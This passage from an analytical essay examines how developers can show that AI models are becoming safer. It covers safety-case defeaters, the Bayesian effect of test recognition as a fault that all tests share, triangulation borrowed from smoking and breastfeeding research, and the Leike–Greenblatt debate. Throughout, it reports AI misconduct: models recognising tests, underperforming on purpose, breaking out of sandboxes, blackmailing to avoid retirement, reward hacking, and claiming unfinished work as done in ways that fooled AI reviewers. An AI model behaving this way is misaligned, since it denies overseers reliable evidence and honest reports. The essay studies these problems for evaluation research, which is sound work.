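These support the main claim only if the test tasks and the sampled real sessions cover ordinary coding work, and if "authorised" means the same thing throughout. Engineers call such assumptions side-claims. Writing them down shows reviewers where to look for gaps in the argument.

The next table applies the seven types of evidence to this case and pairs each item with a doubt that the developer should record beside it.

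| Type of evidence | What it would be here | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Red-teamers tempt both models to exceed their permissions | The new model may be better at recognising staged temptations |
| Comparative benchmarking | Both models do the same tasks, with counts of how many improved and how many got worse | The tasks may target the old model's known weaknesses |
| Operational and field data | Confirmed unauthorised actions in real sessions | Users may give the new model different work, and monitors may catch less of what it does |
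| Mechanistic | Researchers look inside the model for signs of concealment or test recognition | Their tools may miss some kinds of concealment |
| Expert-derived | Outside experts judge disputed actions without knowing which model took them | The experts may all use the developer's definition of "authorised" |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof that the sandbox blocks certain actions | The proof covers only the rules it describes |
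| Model-based risk analysis | A simulation of how many unauthorised actions to expect in a year | The simulation repeats any errors in the rates it starts from |

A case with all seven types of evidence isn't necessarily stronger than one with three. The proof about the sandbox would hold for the old model too, so it doesn't show that the new one is better. The simulation uses rates from the tests and the monitoring, so it can't confirm those rates.

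In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, many safety cases didn't state whether their evidence was independent, how much it covered or how recent it was. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. Many cases would therefore offer little support for the second narrower claim.

Lee and colleagues' worked example shows how easily a comparative case can look stronger than it is. In a government pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with the model 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is at least as reliable. But the 0.2-point difference is less than half a bid, and a process with 4.9% inconsistency would also have met their 5% threshold. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, because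 two reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

### Recording the doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, gives doubts a formal place in the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They call a doubt a defeater and distinguish three ways in which it can weaken a case, all of which apply to GPT-6 Astra:

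- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Astra's unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations, for example, would count against a claim that it stays within its authorised scope in every kind of work.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself. If people reread the flagged actions and found that the judge model had misread many of them, the count of flags would be unreliable.
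- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The fall in Astra's flags is an example, because its written reasoning also reveals less.

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If nobody has checked whether the new model recognises the tests, the third narrower claim and the main claim are both unsupported, however good the scores are. The developer can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining risk after assessing it.

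Changing the argument often means narrowing the claim. The example claim above covers only ordinary coding work, so a bad result on hacking tasks wouldn't refute it. Narrowing is legitimate, but a developer could narrow a claim until it is true but useless, so the safety case should state what the developer removed and why.

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for the safety of their own systems, much as defence lawyers argue for their clients. They want people inside the company, and then outsiders, to challenge those arguments. An outside review of a missile defence system, for instance, uncovered a risk of accidental launch. The comparison with a court works only if the challengers can see the evidence itself, rather than a summary, and have enough time to examine it.

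### Putting a number on confidence

Assurance 2.0 can also turn an argument into a probability. Barrett and colleagues tried this on one part of the cyberattack argument. It claims that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This requires three things to happen on time:

1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
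2. Staff revise the safety case within five days.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one more day.

For illustration, they gave these steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and also gave probabilities to four side-claims. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways of combining such numbers. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that the claims are independent. The three steps alone give 0.43, and including the side-claims lowers this to 0.2. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts, each being 1 minus a probability, and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts about the three steps are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3. Including the doubts about the side-claims pushes the result below zero, which counts as zero.

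The second method gives a valid lower limit even if the doubts are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence. The limit holds because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts (0.95 to the power 1/7). An argument with 50 parts would require about 99.9% confidence in each. Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence that executives will shut down a profitable model on time.

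Barrett and colleagues could therefore calculate how much confidence the argument needed, but not how much was justified. They tried to estimate the probabilities of individual doubts by having 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies estimated a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that developers would have reasons to avoid a shutdown. Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, which shows that it is repeatable. The estimates could still be wrong, because copies of one model have the same blind spots.

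Barrett and colleagues found the panel better calibrated than the human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. That is some evidence in the panel's favour, but all of those questions had definite yes-or-no outcomes, and there is no comparable record of frontier developers deciding whether to shut down a model.

Graydon and Holloway also criticised numerical methods for assessing confidence, finding that they could give implausible results and that their proponents rarely tested them against experiments or history. In a separate study, researchers interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Each added step in an argument also lowers the total confidence, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one that leaves steps out.

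Bloomfield and Rushby think their method escapes the first criticism because it applies numbers only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. Even so, they put little weight on the absolute values and recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument, which is the sensible use. In the calculation above, for example, improving the detection step from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the product by a third, while making the revision step perfect would raise it by only a ninth.

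### When several tests share a fault

When every step in an argument must hold, each added step lowers confidence in the conclusion. Several pieces of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, but by less if one fault could make them all wrong.

Suppose a new model passes a benchmark, a red-team exercise and an automated audit. If the model has improved, it passes each with probability 0.8. If it hasn't, it passes each with probability 0.2. Each pass is therefore four times as likely for an improved model. If the three results are independent, together they multiply the odds of improvement by 4³ = 64. A reader who began with even odds would now be about 98.5% confident that the model has improved.

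Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the model recognises these tests as tests and passes all of them, whether or not it has improved. The chance of three passes becomes

- if the model has improved: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.512 = 0.6584
- if it hasn't: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.3056

The factor is 0.6584 / 0.3056 = 2.15, and confidence is only 68%. The three results look the same as before, but they are now worth less than a single trustworthy pass. Even a small chance of a shared fault makes a large difference:

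| Chance that the model recognises the tests | Factor from three passes | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 29 | 96.6% |
| 10% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 30% | 2.15 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |

Better tests of the same kind can't overcome a fault they all share. If there is a probability f of a fault that makes every test pass, an unimproved model has at least probability f of passing them all. An improved model's probability of passing can't exceed 1, so a full set of passes can multiply the odds that the model has improved by at most 1/f. If f is 30%, that factor is at most 3.3, which raises 50% confidence to at most 77%, even if the tests are otherwise perfect.

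Passing more tests of the same kind can weaken the evidence for improvement. A fourth pass lowers the factor from 2.15 to 1.95, and after ten passes it is 1.25. An improved model that doesn't recognise the tests would pass all ten only 11% of the time, so the longer a perfect record gets, the more it suggests that the model recognises them.

Evidence with a different weakness helps much more. Suppose a study of real sessions also favours improvement by a factor of 4, and the AI's ability to recognise tests couldn't have affected the result. The combined factor is 2.15 × 4 = 8.6, and confidence rises to 90%. A fourth test as good as this study but with the same fault as the first three would have lowered confidence to 66%.

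A formula that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0 shows why. New evidence multiplies confidence in a claim by

P(new evidence, if the claim is true, given the old evidence) / P(new evidence, given the old evidence)

After three passes, a fourth pass on the same kind of test has a 92% chance of happening if the model has not improved and an 89% chance if it has, so it multiplies the odds of improvement by 0.97. The favourable result from real sessions had a 61% chance of happening if the model has not improved and an 80% chance if it has, so it multiplies the odds by 1.31. New evidence is most valuable when it would be surprising if the claim were false, so it helps to add evidence that would fail for a different reason than the evidence already collected.

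Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can provide no more information than that policy reveals. Kaur also suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its sources can jointly support. But Kaur hasn't worked this idea out formally and doubts that it can handle cases that mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

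The 30% in the example is a judgement, not a measurement. It isn't the share of transcripts that show signs of recognition, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The calculation also assumes that recognition always helps, but in OpenAI's study, models that misread the purpose of a test did worse. A developer should therefore publish the factor for several values of f, as in the table, so that readers can use their own value.

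### Which evidence shares which faults

Test recognition is only one shared fault. Two tests may also use the same judge model, or the same developer may have designed both and decided what to publish. This table gives the usual situation for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Relies on a judge model that other tests may also use | Developer controls it | Looks like a test to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
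| Public benchmark, run by the developer | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Automated audit | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Red-teaming by outside experts | Sometimes | Partly, through access | Yes |
| Interpretability on test transcripts | Often | Yes, for closed models | Yes |
| Monitoring of real use | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
| Outside study of users' sessions | Usually | No | Rarely |
| Reports from users | No | No | Rarely |

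A developer's own benchmark and automated audit often share all three faults, so an audit adds little evidence to a good benchmark score unless someone has ruled those faults out. Monitoring avoids the test-like setting but may use the same judge model as the audit. If that model wrongly passes a certain kind of behaviour, it will do so in both places. Having people check a random sample of its verdicts takes relatively little work and can catch these shared errors.

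Judge models are likely to become a bigger problem. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to verify that oversight. If a developer's own model judges its successor, the two may share blind spots, and the judge would then miss the failures that the new model inherited.

User reports share none of these faults, but they have serious faults of their own because people notice some failures and miss others. They are still valuable in combination with a benchmark because their errors have little to do with the benchmark's errors. The table leaves out some faults, such as a wrong definition of "authorised", which would affect every row that uses it.

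### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose that, from one model to the next, the failure rate falls from 20% to 5% in staged tests but rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000 sessions in real use. The new model fails a quarter as often in the tests and one and a half times as often in real use. The average of these two ratios is 0.875, which suggests that the new model fails slightly less often, but that is true in neither setting. The average also hides the most important finding, that the tests no longer predict real use.

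When results conflict, testers should first check whether they concern the same property. If they don't, as may be the case with OpenAI's and AISI's findings on Astra, testers should make two separate claims, in this case one about ordinary work and one about hacking. If they do, testers can remove one difference between the tests at a time, for example by scoring the real sessions with the judge from the staged tests. If the conflict then disappears, the difference in judges caused it.

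If the evidence still conflicts, the calculation should include the possible faults as well as the two hypotheses about the model. In the example of the three passes, suppose there is a 30% chance that the model recognises tests, and that real use now points against improvement by a factor of 4. Someone who treated the tests as independent would get 64 / 4 = 16, or 94% confidence in improvement, and would dismiss the evidence from real use as noise. Including the chance that the model recognises tests, which would affect all three passes, reduces the factor to 2.15 / 4 = 0.54 and confidence to 35%.

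The conflict also suggests that the model recognised the tests. Three passes raise the probability of this from 30% to 62%, and the bad result from real use raises it to 80%. The developer would learn more from finding out whether the model recognises the tests than from running another test.

Conflicting results can strengthen a case. Suppose the model passes two of the three tests and fails the third. In this simplified example, a model that recognised the tests would have passed them all, so the failure rules out recognition. The remaining factor is 4, or 80% confidence, which is higher than the 68% from three passes. Real models may recognise one test and not another, so a failure would not fully rule out recognition. But a developer who leaves out the one bad result may still be removing the best evidence that the good results are genuine.

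Some conflicts between results will remain when a company has to decide whether to release a model. The safety case should then record both results and mark the broad claim as unsupported. The company can still decide by asking which mistake would do more harm. If the harm would be irreversible, it should act on the worse result, even if it thinks the better one is more likely to be right.

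## Can agreeing evidence establish progress without a decisive test?

Weighing several tests together means judging how likely they are to share a fault, and people can always dispute that judgement. So can agreement among imperfect tests ever settle whether AI is getting safer? One answer is yes, because medicine has reached firm conclusions this way. Another is that agreement proves little unless the developer commits in advance to one main measure. The most sceptical answer is that agreement can establish progress on everyday failures but not on catastrophes, which are rare and which a capable system might conceal.

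### How researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer

In the early twentieth century, new lung cancer cases among British men rose about fifteenfold. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that people at first blamed better diagnosis or car exhaust. Researchers could not run the decisive experiment, which would have assigned people at random to smoke for decades, so they had to combine weaker studies.

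In a case-control study, researchers compare the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer. Two German studies did this in 1939 and 1943. Patients looking for a reason for their illness may overstate how much they smoked, and the comparison group may be badly chosen. Korteweg (1956) worried about the choice of comparison group in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, even though every case-control study pointed to smoking. In a cohort study, researchers record who smokes, follow everyone for years and count the deaths. This relies much less on patients' memories, but the people who take part may be healthier than average.

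The US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence on smoking and lung cancer in 1964. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives the main figures. Across 25 case-control studies, the odds of lung cancer were 5.43 times as high for smokers as for nonsmokers. Across seven cohort studies, smokers died of it 10.8 times as often, and the ratio was at least 4.9 in every cohort.

Two studies of tobacco workers by the American Tobacco Company found no extra deaths. They compared a workforce that smoked heavily with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and they didn't record which workers smoked. The Surgeon General's committee set the studies aside because these faults would have hidden a real effect.

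There was still the possibility that some hidden trait, such as a gene, made people both smoke and get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered this in 1959 by working out how strong the trait would have to be. Suppose it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k, and that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have it. If smoking itself does nothing, smokers will get lung cancer more often by a factor of

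[1 + (k − 1)p₁] / [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

This ratio can't exceed k, the value it takes when every smoker has the trait and no non-smoker does, so a trait that triples the risk can't explain more than a threefold difference. The ratio also can't exceed p₁ / p₀. To explain a ratio of 10.8, the trait would have to raise the risk at least 10.8-fold and be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 80% of smokers had it, no more than 7.4% of non-smokers could. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

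The same reasoning applies to the fall in breakouts from Anthropic's weakened sandbox, from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the new model were no safer, and only behaved well when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise at least 85% of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/21). For a fall to 18%, it would have to recognise at least 14%. A large improvement is therefore harder to attribute to test recognition alone than a small one.

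The case against smoking was stronger in one respect, because nobody could point to a hidden trait strong enough to explain the cancers. In AI, test recognition is an obvious candidate for such a trait, and a recognition rate of 85% isn't absurd for a sandbox that may be easy to recognise.

Korteweg accepted that nobody would ever prove mathematically that smoking causes cancer. He asked for strong indications that it does, and for a high improbability that something else was the main cause. That standard is also sensible for claims that AI is getting safer.

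### Triangulation

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) turned this way of reasoning into a method. Triangulation compares several approaches that address the same question but have different and largely unrelated main biases. Researchers must allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed to the suspected cause. They must also name each approach's main biases and, where possible, the direction in which each bias shifts the result. Ideally, some biases shift it in opposite directions.

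One of their examples shows why agreement alone isn't enough. A review of cohort studies, with analyses of up to 355,301 participants, found that people who had been breastfed had a lower body mass index later in life. But in rich countries, better-off mothers breastfeed more, and their children tend to be slimmer for other reasons. More cohort studies of the same kind would probably have had the same bias.

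Lawlor and colleagues therefore looked at approaches that wouldn't share it. In five low- and middle-income countries, where better-off mothers didn't breastfeed more, there was no such link. In Belarus, researchers had randomly assigned 17,046 new mothers to a breastfeeding programme or ordinary care. The programme greatly increased breastfeeding but made no difference to the children's body mass index at age 6 or 11. If the programme had also encouraged healthier habits in general, breastfeeding would have looked more beneficial, so this bias couldn't explain the lack of effect.

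They also checked an outcome that breastfeeding can't affect, whether pigeons had got into the family's home. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven, and less likely by about the same margin to have had pigeons indoors. Whatever explained the difference in pigeons probably explained the difference in obesity as well. Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control.

OpenAI could test how much of the fall in GPT-6 Astra's flags comes from its less revealing reasoning. Testers could count how often the old and new models mention a harmless action, such as opening a file, in their reasoning, and compare this with the computer's log of opened files. If Astra opens as many files as the old model but mentions them half as often, its reasoning has become less informative, and the fall in flags is weak evidence of better behaviour.

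Biases can also point in opposite directions in AI testing. Staged tests favour a newer model that is better at recognising them. Real use may count against it, because people give a more capable model harder and riskier work. If an expert red team attacks the old model first and the new one months later, its added practice also counts against the new model. If the new model still looks safer on all three, none of these biases alone can explain the agreement.

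Applying several statistical methods to one dataset isn't triangulation, because the data's faults affect them all. Similarly, scoring the same transcripts against five rubrics mainly tests the rubrics. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score how well models hold emotional-support conversations. Scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge, so a rerun can give consistent scores while revealing little about the judge's errors. Because human ratings of such conversations agree poorly, Huang and colleagues offer three other checks on their scores, and acknowledge that two of them rely on the same judges.

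### When varied evidence lowers confidence

Philosophers have shown that varied evidence does not always support a claim better than uniform evidence. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give a numerical example that is easy to adapt to AI testing.

Suppose a team looks for two different signs that a model has become safer. A safer model shows each sign 33% of the time, and a model that isn't safer shows it 1% of the time. There is a 75% chance that the team's method is sound, an 8% chance that it always reports a sign, and a 17% chance that it never does. A reader starts with even odds that the model is safer. The results are as follows:

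| What the reader learns | Confidence that the model is safer |
|---|---|
| The team reports one sign | 79% |
| The team looks for the same sign again and reports it | 79% |
| The team reports the other sign as well | 67% |
| A second team with a wholly separate method reports the other sign | 93% |

The other sign lowers confidence because even a safer model would show both signs only about one time in nine. The two reports are more likely if the team's method always gives a positive result, so the probability that the team has such a method rises from 8% to 67%.

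Testing more properties with the same method can therefore weaken the case for progress. If one judge model's scores show better refusal, better honesty and fewer unauthorised actions, a reader may reasonably suspect that the judge is unreliable. Varying the methods is safer if they fail for different reasons. Claveau and Grenier prove that, in their model, two sources with wholly separate faults always give more support than two that share every fault. Between these extremes, a little more independence can still reduce the support. A small increase in the variety of things tested reduced support in around 28% of the combinations of assumptions they examined. That isn't the probability of meeting the problem in practice, but these exceptions are why they call the preference for varied evidence an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

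Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that two positive reports from one doubtful instrument can raise confidence more than one report from each of two. In one of their examples, confidence rose to 80% with one instrument and 77% with two. They assumed that a broken instrument answers at random. If a broken instrument would rarely give a positive report, two positive reports suggest that the instrument works. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction, and found that completely independent sources then give stronger support again. Test recognition is closer to a steady bias than to a random error, so a developer can't use Bovens and Hartmann's result to defend relying on one test.

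Outside philosophy, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found in *Too good to be true* (2016) that apparently stronger evidence can reduce certainty in archaeology, in court and in cryptography. In some cryptographic tests, ignoring a small chance of systemic failure made the rate of missed errors look up to 2⁸⁰ times lower than it was. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a similar result for software. If an assessor gives any weight to the possibility that test runs tend to succeed or fail together, more failure-free runs will eventually lower confidence that the software is reliable.

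#### When the evidence disagrees

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, thinks the more basic problem with agreement is that it is rare. In his example of how influenza spreads, doctors' experience suggested close contact, while mathematical models and some animal experiments suggested transmission through the air. Using many methods produced this conflict and offered no way to resolve it. He also cites a disputed case from biology in which several ways of preparing samples for the electron microscope all showed a cell structure that scientists now regard as an artefact.

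But disagreement can be informative when researchers know how their methods differ. Lawlor and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the effect of lower blood pressure on heart disease. Genetic studies found the largest benefit, cohort studies a smaller one and drug trials the smallest. The expected biases would have produced a different order. The genetic studies compared people whose blood pressure had differed all their lives, while the cohorts covered about 13 years and the trials under 5. Once researchers allowed for duration, the results were broadly consistent and suggested that the benefit grows the longer blood pressure stays lower.

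A developer whose tests conflict should look for a difference of this kind. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) argue in *Persistent evidential discordance* that scientists can rationally disagree when nobody finds one. In that case, a claim of progress should wait.

### The case for one headline measure

Suppose a developer tracks 20 measures and its new model is exactly as safe as the old one. If luck moves each measure up or down independently and with equal probability, there is an 87% chance that at least eight will improve. The developer can then publish only eight that improved, and all the published evidence will agree. None of the safeguards against biased tests would help, because the tests are unbiased and the error comes from choosing which results to publish.

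Fixing one headline measure in advance removes that freedom. The public can follow the number for years, as it does with road deaths, and a regulator can set a threshold for it in a rule. With 20 measures, a company that misses a target can point to another measure that improved, and few outsiders have time to judge whether the excuse is good.

This objection is right about selection, but a developer can also solve the problem without relying on one number, by committing in advance to the whole set of measures and publishing every result. If the model hasn't improved, 15 or more of 20 independent measures will rise only about 2% of the time, so widespread agreement is again evidence of improvement. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* similarly describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers deliberately choose complementary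 approaches before they have the results.

The commitment needs to specify how to score each measure, which way the measure is likely to err, and which results would count against the claim. It can still include a simple rule for a regulator, such as rejecting the claim if any listed measure worsens by more than two points. The developer might list only measures it expects to improve, so outsiders should choose some of the measures. Tests also go out of date as models gain new abilities. New tests can be added, but the old ones should stay on the list until a date set in advance.

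A single number has its own problems. Developers train towards it, as Goodhart's law predicts, and if it is an average, it can hide a decline. Huang and colleagues scored 49 models on nine aspects of emotional support, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for restraint, which means knowing when not to give advice, fell by 2.44 points. The average of all nine fell by only 0.32, which would have given someone watching only that number little reason to investigate. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and not try to solve the problem, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points, so it still had the ability.

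If a headline number measures only one thing, there is nothing to compare it with when it goes wrong. METR's time horizon is about the closest thing AI has to a headline measure, though it measures ability, not safety. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating.

Road deaths work fairly well as a headline number because police and doctors count them, and a car maker can hardly lower the count without preventing deaths. AI has no equivalent yet, since the number of reported incidents depends heavily on how hard companies look and what they disclose. If independent bodies counted a well-defined harm, such as confirmed break-ins by AI agents, a headline number would be much more useful.

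### When the system can shape the evidence

The strongest reason to doubt that the smoking case carries over to AI is that a model may behave differently when it is being studied, whereas a tumour does not. Triangulation needs methods with unrelated biases, but a model that recognises tests can bias them all in the same way. More generally, Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that scientific methods can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be independent enough to justify an argument from agreement.

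Astra's undetected underperformance and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning give this worry some empirical support. Neither case shows a model deceiving its developer on its own initiative over a long period, but both show that a model's output can defeat the methods meant to check it.

Catastrophes are also too rare to sample, as the earlier calculation about clean runs showed. And evidence from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. Human lungs didn't change between the first smoking studies and 1964, so every new study added to earlier findings, whereas each new AI model is partly a new object of study. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of a sandbox where earlier models had given up, so years of good results with those models would have been weak evidence that the sandbox could contain a more persistent one.

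The best reply is to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. One way is to check the model's actions instead of its account of them, as V3AST-Bench does. A persuasive explanation then can't change the result, though the model could still behave better in the test than elsewhere.

Another way is to assume that the model is hostile and test whether the safeguards would hold anyway. Human experts can attack the sandbox and the monitors, as the UK AI Security Institute has begun to do with companies' internal monitors. This avoids relying on the model's good intentions, but the experts must be at least as good as the model at finding weaknesses, which is becoming harder to guarantee as models get better at hacking. Testers could use the model as the attacker instead, but it may hold back.

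Evidence of this kind is valuable because test recognition, the shared fault that cut the factor from 64 to 2.15 in the earlier example, can't affect all of it. But so far it mainly supports narrow claims, such as that an agent with particular tools and permissions caused less damage than its predecessor, or that a particular safeguard stops a particular set of attacks. It is much weaker support for a claim that nothing could get out of a developer's test environment, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. It also provides almost no information about open-weight models that people run without safeguards.

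The fallback for the worst harms is to show that the model lacks the ability to cause them. This also depends on the model's cooperation, because a model that underperforms on purpose looks incapable. Until testers can reliably detect deliberate underperformance, failing to get a dangerous result from a strong model will be weaker evidence than failing to get one from a weak model.

### Which progress claims agreement can support

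Agreement among imperfect tests is strong evidence of progress when these conditions hold:

1. Someone fixed the full set of measures, and how to score them, before the results came in, and then published every result.
2. The measures concern the same property in the same kind of use, or the developer can explain how the differences affect the results.
3. They would go wrong for different reasons, and at least one is likely to err against the claim.
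4. The improvement is larger than any plausible shared fault could produce.
5. At least one result doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.
6. The failure is common enough for tests or monitoring to catch it.

The table applies them to some typical claims.

| Claim | Can agreement support it now? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The new model complies with openly harmful requests less often than the old one | Yes | Testers can run old and new attacks on both models, and people can check the answers |
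| It causes less damage in ordinary coding work | Yes | Programs can check the outcome, and outsiders can study real sessions |
| Experts need longer to jailbreak it for a named kind of misuse | Yes, for that kind of misuse | One team can attack both models in the same weeks |
| It takes fewer unauthorised actions during long unsupervised tasks | Not yet | Nobody outside the company knows what share of such actions the monitors catch for each model |
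| It behaves as well when it thinks nobody is watching | No | Testers can't be sure what the model believes about being watched |
| It is less likely to cause a catastrophe | No | The event is too rare to count, and the model may influence the evidence |
| The AI industry causes less total harm than a year ago | No | Use, detection and disclosure all change at once |

A "yes" means only that the methods exist, and a developer still has to use them and publish its list of measures before the release. The claim about long unsupervised tasks is the closest to becoming testable. Testing it would require a detection rate for each model, measured on planted cases that outsiders help choose.

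## A worked case: did models become better aligned in 2025 and 2026?

In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that both found alignment was going better than they had expected.

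In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, set out the evidence for the claim that models follow their developers' and users' intentions better than before. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, challenged it in April. The claim is too vague to test as it stands. The evidence on each side concerns three different properties: how often a model misbehaves in staged scenarios, whether it finishes difficult work and reports honestly on it, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

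### The case for progress

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) starts with the models of early 2025, which worried Leike enough that he wrote an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release. In a staged scenario, most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being retired.

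Leike's main evidence is Anthropic's automated audit, whose scenarios include a shopping assistant on the dark web. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. He adds that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time and that GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

Leike says that fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions also suggest improvement. He also addresses the worry that newer models only seem better aligned because they recognise the audit as a test. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals to estimate how much this recognition mattered. While developing Opus 4.5, they found a training dataset that made the model more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding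 most of the misbehaviour, misbehaviour should have risen as awareness fell. This is fairly good evidence, although other changes in training may have helped, and Leike gives no figure for the size of the effect. He also says he can't speak for other companies' models, so the reported improvement at OpenAI and Google lacks this support.

Leike calls the audit "very imperfect" but the best alignment measure available, and says it has guided Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment. Guiding that work makes the audit weaker evidence. Anthropic created training examples and rewards to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. The models may have learned a general lesson or learned to recognise such scenarios, and the rate in staged scenarios can't distinguish between the two.

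Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a more guarded version of the claim in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions rather than plot data. He thinks that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written guidelines for their behavior. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) remain unsolved.

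Barak's main reason for hope is that models show no significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others. He adds that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. His optimism therefore depends on models not scheming, which developers can't fully check by measuring alignment.

### Greenblatt's experience with hard tasks

Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research) criticizes AI models' everyday conduct. In his work, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making that clear. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task.

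In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add any of the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It said that it hadn't done the restructuring only when he asked directly.

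A model like this could do well on an honesty test that asks it direct questions and still mislead a user who doesn't know what to ask. Greenblatt also found that AI reviewers sometimes believed the first model's account, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. An audit that relies on an AI judge may have the same weakness.

He says the models behaved considerably worse than he would have expected from their system cards. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual use of the models and part to Anthropic overfitting to its own metrics and its own staff's experience. He suspects commercial incentives or other biases may explain the rest.

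His caveats are substantial. He gives models hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and often leaves them to run for a long time without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. He can't always tell misalignment from lack of ability, and he doesn't think the models are pursuing hidden goals. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

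### A level and a change

Greenblatt's evidence is mostly about how models behaved in early 2026, while Leike's claim is about how they changed during 2025. Models could oversell their work often in 2026 and still do it less than a year earlier. Greenblatt considers this possibility, but he can't test it because he didn't use earlier models in the same way.

His comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is also mixed. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often, which he attributes mostly to its ability to work with 1 million tokens of text instead of 200,000. But it cheated more, though he had started giving it harder tasks at about the same time.

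His stronger objection to the audit is that misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do, and a fixed set of tasks falls further below that limit as models improve. Suppose an old model can handle tasks of up to two hours and misreports its work on 30% of the two-hour ones. Its successor can also handle eight-hour tasks, and misreports its work on 10% of the two-hour tasks and 30% of the eight-hour ones.

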